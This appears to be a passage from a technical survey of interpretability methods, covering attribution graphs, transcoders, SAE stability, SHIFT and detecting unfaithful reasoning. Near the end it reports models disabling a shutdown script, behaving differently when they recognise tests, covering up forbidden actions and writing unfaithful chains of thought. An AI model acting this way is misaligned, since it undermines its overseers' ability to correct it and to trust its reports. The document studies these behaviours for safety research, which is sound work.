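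An intervention distinguishes the two accounts. If we set e to 0 in the example, the model's i drops to 0, because g alone isn't enough to keep it at 1. The CLT's graph has no arrow from e to i, so it predicts that i will stay at 1.

The sparsity penalty encourages this kind of shortcut because it uses the length of all a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a joined length of √2, or about 1.4, while two separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 2. For N layers, the lengths are √N and N. The tanh in the penalty widens the gap, since a strongly active feature adds about 1 to the penalty however many layers it writes to. Nothing else in the training objective encourages keeping an intermediate step.

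The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" may be a natural example, since the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features appears in the per-layer graph but not in the CLT graph. Merging layers is harmless if they all add to the same Copenhagen direction, as parts of one large MLP layer would, but it is a mistake if a later layer's output depends on "Denmark". Ameisen and colleagues say the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the exchange happens in the original model. One could test this by suppressing "Denmark" partway through the original model and checking whether the later Copenhagen features weaken.

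There are also signs of skipping across whole models. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the positive arrow weight in the CLT graphs came from features in the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders it came about equally from all layers. Some of this difference is intended, because a CLT is meant to represent a repeated concept once, at the layer where it first appears. The two sets of Gemma transcoders also came from different research groups, so other differences in training may have contributed.

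The choice of transcoder can change how a reader explains the model's output. Gemma 2 2B has memorised a common software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, features for words like "sell" combine with features for present-tense verbs in lists. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features, so the model appears simply to have retrieved a memorised text. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the verb features affect the original model, although it doesn't prove that every step in the per-layer graph is real. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT might be right about this prompt and that the per-layer transcoders might have added some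 structure that the model doesn't have.

### Training for the same computation

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. Olah's toy model takes the absolute value of every number in a list, which a network can do exactly with two neurons per number, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Transcoders trained on random lists learned these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. Although the model processes this list like any other, the transcoder learned an extra feature for it, because one active feature is sparser than three.

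In a simplified version, the extra feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three places. For (1, 1, 1), it correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). If we lower the first number to 0.9, the model outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). So the transcoder gives the correct output for the original list but wrongly makes all three outputs depend on the first number.

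Olah's proposed remedy compares exactly these dependencies. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference between the model's table and the transcoder's:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

Computing the full tables would take a lot of compute, but the penalty can be estimated with much less by comparing how the two layers respond to small changes in random directions. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, though some of the other features remained slightly wrong. A transcoder might also lower the penalty without matching the layer any better, by using features that have large weights but are barely active. And if the model's neurons are in superposition, a perfect match would be undesirable. A feature spread over ten neurons comes with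 nine small, irrelevant dependencies, which a good transcoder should leave out.

Researchers can also use Jacobians to evaluate existing transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does this for six public transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders' Jacobians had a cosine similarity to the model's that was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a sparse selection of neurons. Nearly all of the transcoders' similarity came from features that amounted to single neurons. So when a graph of neurons is small enough to read, it is more faithful than a graph of transcoder features and takes less compute.

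Matching the original model's output more closely does not ensure that the graph shows the original's mechanism. The joint post introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describes an attempt to fine-tune transcoders for GPT-2 so that the whole replacement model would predict the same next tokens as the original. The divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs' replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

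Another proposal is to train CLTs in which each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Training learns a mask M of zeros and ones over the virtual weights V, so that, leaving out offsets, the activation of a feature t is

$$a_t = \sigma\left(\sum_s M_{s \to t}\, V_{s \to t}\, a_s\right)$$

where σ is the activation function. Two features are then connected either on every prompt or on none, which would give each feature a short, fixed list of inputs. In an early trial on Pythia-70M, the CLTs became more accurate as the number of connections rose, and many of the connections made sense. With a median of about 100 connections per feature, though, most of the dictionary's features never became active, and the researcher doubted that the result was more informative than a list of the largest ordinary virtual weights.

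A separate training term keeps the sparse version close to an ordinary CLT that reads the original model's activations at every layer. But having few connections doesn't by itself prevent skipping. In the network with inputs a to d, the unfaithful CLT would have a perfect score, since none of its features depends on any other.

There are more direct remedies for skipping. One is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately, so that the penalty for writing to N layers grows with N instead of √N. Someone who informally tried this on CLTs for Qwen3 saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. Another is to let each feature write only to the next five layers. This would at least stop a feature from jumping across most of the model, and CLTs would take much less compute to train.

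The problem also occurs outside transcoders. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* argues that even in weight-sparse models, searching for the smallest circuit that still performs a task can produce a misleading explanation.

### Features that depend on the random seed

A graph can also be unreliable because its nodes depend on the random weights from which the dictionary's training starts. These weights are determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M,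 and 30% for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Many of these could be given good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature it was paired with in another SAE was almost unrelated. A clear label is therefore not evidence that a second run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

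The size of the problem depends heavily on the settings. Larger dictionaries shared fewer features, longer training increased the overlap, and ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK ones. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. It also found that statistics from a single run predict fairly well which features are stable, so a researcher could flag doubtful nodes without training more dictionaries.

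The best reply comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used other models and also required the encoder directions to match. Most features were either stable, reappearing nearly always, or unstable, reappearing hardly ever. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The test removed more unstable features because they are active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

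Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs cover much the same region of the activation space. Suppose three features in one SAE point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and those in another point along

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

Both sets of directions can describe every point in the space. But their closest directions have a cosine of only 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.7 the SAEs would seem to have nothing in common. In such a case, the two runs pick out the same part of the activity as important and differ only in how they divide it.

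This is reassuring about what the features contain, but a graph also needs the arrows between them. Li tested whether arrows survive a change of seed, using SAEs for two successive layers of Pythia-70M. The arrows between the layers form a matrix W = EJD, where D contains the decoder directions of the first SAE, J describes how the model's own layer responds to small changes, and E contains the encoder directions of the second SAE. Suppose we can write seed A's decoder directions as combinations of seed B's, with the coefficients in a matrix P, and its encoder directions likewise, with the coefficients in a matrix Q. J belongs to the model and is the same for both seeds, so

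$$W_A = Q\, W_B\, P$$

and we can compute one seed's graph from the other's without matching any features one to one.

In practice the combinations are approximate, so Li measured how much of seed A's graph they recover. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than a graph without arrows. For the features active in A, the score was 0.85 using all of B's features and 0.47 using only those active in B. Most of this loss came from excluding features just below the TopK cutoff. Adding back the tenth of B's inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%.

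The two seeds therefore describe much the same connections, but each omits a different part of them because features just below the cutoff count as inactive. This supports the idea that the connections come from the model, but a single graph still misses some of them because it contains only the active features. Matching features one to one also works poorly, scoring 0.22 on the whole graph, compared with 0.57 for sparse combinations. These results come from TopK SAEs on a very small model, and cross-layer transcoders may be more or less consistent.

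### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Even with fixed nodes, more than one circuit may explain the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the tests of causal abstraction on the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces. Keeping only the smallest faithful circuits often left many candidates. For example, two identical circuits in parallel are equally simple, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them.

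Larger models have the same problem, though it is less clear-cut. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits for toxic text and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Gemma 2 2B, then repeated the search with a new sample of example prompts. The number of arrows the two searches shared, divided by the number found in either, was 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. But the steering directions derived from the circuits were nearly identical, with average cosines of 0.90 and 0.97. These directions average over many features, so they hardly depend on which arrows are in the circuit. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence for any particular arrow.

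A method might even find a mechanism where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found brain activity that seemed to reflect the emotions in the pictures.

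The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. It looks for correlations between the model's activations and whether a review was positive, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Many correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, as one would expect by chance when testing so many. A probe also did better than guessing, even though the network had learned nothing about films or opinions. Other researchers have found interpretable-looking SAE features in transformers with random weights, and sufficiently flexible alignment maps can make a random network appear to implement a given algorithm.

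A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the false correlations but not the other problems. The probe's accuracy, for instance, may be real, because even a random network passes on information about the words it receives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical model that has to answer questions about the network. Its expected error is

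$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\left(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q)\right)\right]$$

where q is a question, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation e gives, and D measures the difference from the true answer. For an attribution graph, a question might be how much the "say 'Austin'" feature falls when someone suppresses "Texas". If a single explanation has the lowest error, the evidence identifies it. If several are tied, researchers should report all of them.

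How good an explanation looks depends heavily on which questions are used to test it. Two parallel circuits look equally good if the only question is whether each can produce the answer alone. It is more informative to test what each does when the other is suppressed, or when its own value is replaced with one from another prompt. Dropping the difficult questions never helps identify the best explanation, because an explanation that was correct on every question will still be correct on the rest, and others may now tie with it.

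The paper also recommends running the same analysis on altered networks. One can randomise all the weights or just one layer, rotate the residual stream, or shuffle the labels. If the real network scores higher than all 20 randomised versions, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Attribution graphs need this control too, since their error terms can make up for useless features. Passing is still weak evidence, because the CLT that skipped a step in the toy network had a perfect reconstruction and would probably have passed easily.

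When results vary between samples, researchers can repeat the search and keep only what recurs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) combines the results of 1,000 searches, each with a different part of the examples removed. In image models, circuits produced this way had an average overlap of 0.97 between runs. This reduces random variation, but a stable method can still return the same wrong circuit every time. It is also unclear how well the approach works for graphs of features in language models.

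Someone who believes the model has one true algorithm might object that this gives up on finding it. The paper answers that such a person needs identifiability most, because evidence that fits several algorithms equally well cannot show which one is true.

### Labels that are broader than the features

An accurate graph can still mislead if its labels are too broad. Ameisen and colleagues say that their labels are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. When they checked their labels for addition, they found that they had confused "6 and 9" with "ends in 5" and had trouble distinguishing features that estimate the sum with different degrees of precision. They suspect that labels such as "harmful request" or "unknown entity" combine features with specialised roles at different depths of the model. A box with such a label may hide several steps, much as a CLT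 does.

Their interventions would not reveal this. They usually suppressed a whole supernode and checked whether other supernodes became stronger or weaker, whereas the graph predicts a specific effect for every feature at every layer. An experiment can confirm that "known entity" features suppress "can't answer" features without showing whether the first group performs one function or several.

A coarse description can still be correct, just as a road map without side streets can correctly show that two towns are connected. Problems arise when someone uses a label to predict what will happen on other prompts, as with the mislabelled addition feature. Tigges and colleagues tested their neuron descriptions by replacing real activations with ones guessed from the description, and the same test would work for the labels in an attribution graph.

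Sometimes the features are instead narrower than the structure they describe. The lookup features for addition would be an example if the model arranges numbers along a helix. If the many small features still capture what the model does, Olah would count this as a problem of simplicity, because it makes the mechanism harder to understand without misrepresenting it. The helix account is also incomplete, since Ameisen and colleagues found important features, such as one for sums that start with 95, that do not fit its periodic pattern.

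### What "the model's own mechanism" could mean

The weakest claim is that the graph's underlying model gives the same output as the original. For an attribution graph, this is true by construction because the error terms make up any difference, so it isn't evidence for a stronger claim. Agreement without the error terms would be more meaningful, but even the best replacement model often chose a different next token from the original. Perfect agreement still wouldn't show that the two models use the same method, since different sorting algorithms can return the same list.

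A stronger claim is that both models respond the same way when someone changes a feature. The intervention tests, which found a correlation of 0.72 and a cosine similarity of about 0.8, support this for strong, nearby effects but not for long chains.

The strongest claim is that the graph's steps match the model's. Researchers can only establish this one step at a time, by changing an intermediate value and checking what depends on it. In the toy network, changing e is enough to reveal the missing step, which no number of tests on the inputs and the final answer would reveal. Whether the claim is true also depends on the level of detail. "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" can correctly describe the order in which concepts influence each other even if the model takes ten layers to get from one to the next.

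The evidence is good for some steps. The swap with California supported the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and graphs of other models contain a similar step, although changing it in the neuron graph did not have the expected effect. Most arrows in a typical graph have no comparable evidence, and the results on skipping give a specific reason to doubt long arrows in graphs made with CLTs. An arrow that runs from the first layers straight to the answer may show a real shortcut in the model or a place where the CLT left something out.

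## When a feature graph is worth building

A graph with some wrong arrows can still be useful if it helps someone do a job better than simpler tools would. A good example is SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and colleagues built on their sparse feature circuits.

### Removing a shortcut from a classifier

SHIFT repairs classifiers that have learned a shortcut because their training data didn't distinguish it from the real task. Marks and colleagues created an extreme case from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They kept only male professors and female nurses, and trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell the two professions apart. Gender predicts the label perfectly in this data, so nothing in training favored profession over gender. On balanced data, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier's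 answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4%.

The repair has four steps:

1. Compute a circuit for the classifier on the original, biased biographies. This gave 67 features.
2. Look at the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it affects, and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
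3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

The table shows accuracy (%) on balanced data. Gender accuracy should be close to 50, which is chance. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
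|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT did better than its main competitor, concept bottleneck probing, which trains a probe using only the similarity between the model's representation and each concept on a list. With further training, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT is for cases where no balanced data exists, since someone who has it can train on it directly and skip the circuit.

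The researchers had designed the dataset, so they knew that gender was the shortcut. A person without that knowledge might judge some features differently. The comparison is also unfair to neurons, because Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of the model's activations as a neuron, including the arbitrary ones that Arora and colleagues later warned about. None of the four steps needs the circuit's arrows, so SHIFT is good evidence for ranking features by causal effect and having a person read the list, but it provides little evidence about whether connecting the features is useful.

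### Checking written reasoning against a graph

Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps may misdescribe how the model reached its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 did. In May 2026, Shen, Tan and colleagues used attribution graphs to detect such cases in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*).

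For each sentence of the reasoning, their method selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed. It computes an attribution graph restricted to those tokens, and a neural network compresses the graph into a vector. Averaging the model's layer 15 activations over the sentence gives a second vector. The method then links each set of vectors into a graph of the whole argument, with one node per sentence, and measures how badly the two graphs match:

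$$\min_{\pi}\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{i,k} \pi_{ik}\, \lVert u_i - v_k \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i,k} \sum_{j,l} \pi_{ik}\, \pi_{jl}\, (U_{ij} - V_{kl})^2$$

Here π pairs the sentences of the two graphs. The first sum compares the vectors $u$ and $v$ of paired sentences, and the second compares the strengths $U$ and $V$ of the links between sentences. The constant α sets the balance between the two sums. A large mismatch counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The method learns from reasoning that human annotators labelled as faithful or unfaithful.

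Accuracy was between 69% and 78% on four datasets, 3.3 to 11.5 percentage points above the best competing method on each. The smallest gain was on the mathematics dataset AQuA, where Shen and colleagues claim 5.4 points in their text, but the difference in their results is 3.3. The best competing method on AQuA was a language model that judged the reasoning just by reading it. Gains in F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, were smaller, at 1.4 to 4.2 points.

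It is unclear how much of this comes from the graphs. Both vectors for a sentence come from inside the model, and Shen and colleagues didn't test a simpler alternative, a probe trained on the layer 15 activations with the same labels. CRV, an earlier detector based on circuits, reached 63.0% on AQuA, compared with 73.7% for the language model judge. The annotators worked from observable signs of unfaithfulness, so their labels don't establish what the model did internally. Detectors trained on one dataset often worked on another, but transfer to or from AQuA was mostly poor.

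### What a graph costs

Building a feature graph usually starts with training a dictionary of features. Marks and colleagues name this step as the main obstacle to using their method on larger models, and training a cross-layer transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of chip-hours. However, the dictionary only has to be trained once, and no training is needed if somebody has already published one or if the model's own neurons work well enough as features.

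The time people spend on inspection is harder to reduce. If each of the 67 features in the SHIFT experiment took two minutes to judge, inspecting them all would take a little over two hours, which is not long for a repair that works on any number of biographies. An attribution graph can have as many nodes or several times more, and it explains only one prompt. Researchers found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so at two hours per graph, each success would take about eight hours, or less if the failures were quick to spot.

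Longer texts take more compute and memory to graph. With 235 active features per token, as in the largest dictionary for Haiku, a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens would have 235,000 feature nodes, and a complete graph would need a backward pass for each. CRV traces every token, and it ran out of memory on two of the four datasets, even on a chip with 80 gigabytes. Shen and colleagues traced only selected tokens, 62% to 69% fewer, which roughly halved the peak memory. But their graphs leave out features at the other tokens, some of which may have mattered.

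### Two large teams change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and uses whatever method works. The team measures progress on "proxy tasks", testable versions of that problem on current models.

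One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024. The researchers had improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without learning whether the features were useful. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would generalise better than ordinary probes, but these classifiers mostly didn't. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected explanations but do worse than probes and steering when a researcher already knows which concept to detect or change. This distinction also applies to graphs. According to the written post, transcoders have similar strengths and weaknesses.

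Nanda and colleagues' favourite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising that they were tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted this direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Using SAE features worked no better than using the simple difference. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could contain concepts related to misalignment, which would make the 8% misleading, but they doubt it does.

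In another of their examples, the researchers explained a model's behavior without access to its internals, which took less work than building an attribution graph would have. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

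Nanda and colleagues recommend spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more complicated. They make an exception for researchers who already have cross-layer transcoders and can easily generate attribution graphs, and say these researchers should use graphs as a standard tool.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now puts more weight on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining models completely had proved difficult, while translating their internal activity into text was proving tractable.

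The change also reflects new demands. Models have become better at solving tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" and what drove their decisions. In principle, a graph should help explain what drove the decisions, since that is a question about causes. But most such incidents involve far more text than the short prompts on which graphs have worked.

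### Reading concepts without a graph

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study, one to write the description and the other to rebuild the activation from it. The pair is rewarded for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information about the activation.

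Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to the descriptions did better than those using other tools.

The descriptions are easy to read but hard to check. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and that the model writing the text can make things up. Training also doesn't directly reward truth, so it doesn't penalize a false sentence that the second model ignores when rebuilding the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods. Lindsey says text readouts, which monitors at Anthropic already rely on,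 aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that gives words instead of sentences. The model's Jacobians describe how small changes in the activations affect later activity. For each layer, the lens averages them over many token positions to get a matrix that converts an activation into a ranking of related tokens. On the Dallas prompt, "Texas" would ideally rank near the top in the middle layers. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readouts. The J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

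Because the matrix is an average, the lens can show that an activation points towards "Texas", but not that "Dallas" caused this or that the model used "Texas" to reach "Austin". A researcher can test the step from "Texas" to "Austin" by intervening, which gives a partial causal account without a graph.

### The case for continuing with full mechanisms

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls one of the original arguments for reverse engineering, that it might reveal safety problems in models that don't exist yet. Proxy tasks are less suited to this, since somebody has to think of the problem before designing a test for it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if every method has to beat simple baselines on a practical task, the methods that survive won't necessarily be those that improve understanding.

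A commenter on the DeepMind post makes the related objection that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Nanda and colleagues agree that part of the field should do curiosity-driven research, but think more people already do it than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. Both sides can be right, since the disagreement is partly about how many people should do each kind of work.

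Cammarata gives a more practical reason to continue. If neurons are as readable as Goodfire's work suggests, researchers can skip the dictionary and have many AI agents test explanations of the network itself. This would reduce both of the main burdens of building a graph, although a readable neuron doesn't guarantee a readable circuit. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

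### Choosing a tool

| Tool | Preparation | Work for each new prompt | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples | One dot product per activation | Is this concept present? |
| Steering | A direction for the concept | Another run of the model | Can this concept change the output? |
| Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer | One matrix product per activation | Which words does this activation point towards? |
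| Natural language autoencoder | Two further-trained copies of the model | Writing a description of each activation | What might the model be representing? |
| Attribution graph | Transcoders, or suitable neurons | Many backward passes, then labelling by hand | Which concepts led to which, and to the output? |

A graph is usually unnecessary if a researcher can already name the possible causes of a behavior. For example, if a refusal might be due to toxicity or to the mention of a demographic group, the researcher can suppress a direction for each separately and see which change stops the refusal.

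A graph is more useful when nobody knows which features are involved, or when the goal is to learn how they combine. In Anthropic's study of harmful intent in multiple-choice questions, steering could show that a refusal feature lowered Haiku's accuracy, but not how. Explaining the effect required tracing the feature's interactions with other features inside the attention heads, interactions that ordinary attribution graphs leave out.

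Graphs can also separate two routes to the same answer. A lens that shows "Texas" can't show whether the model reached "Austin" through Texas or through a direct association with Dallas. The graph contains both routes, so a researcher can use it to choose which features to suppress to compare them.

Even for these questions, the prompt needs to be short, and the important paths have to run through features a person can label rather than through error nodes. The researcher also has to be able to intervene on the original model. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't, and has to rely on changing the prompt and reading whatever reasoning the model writes.
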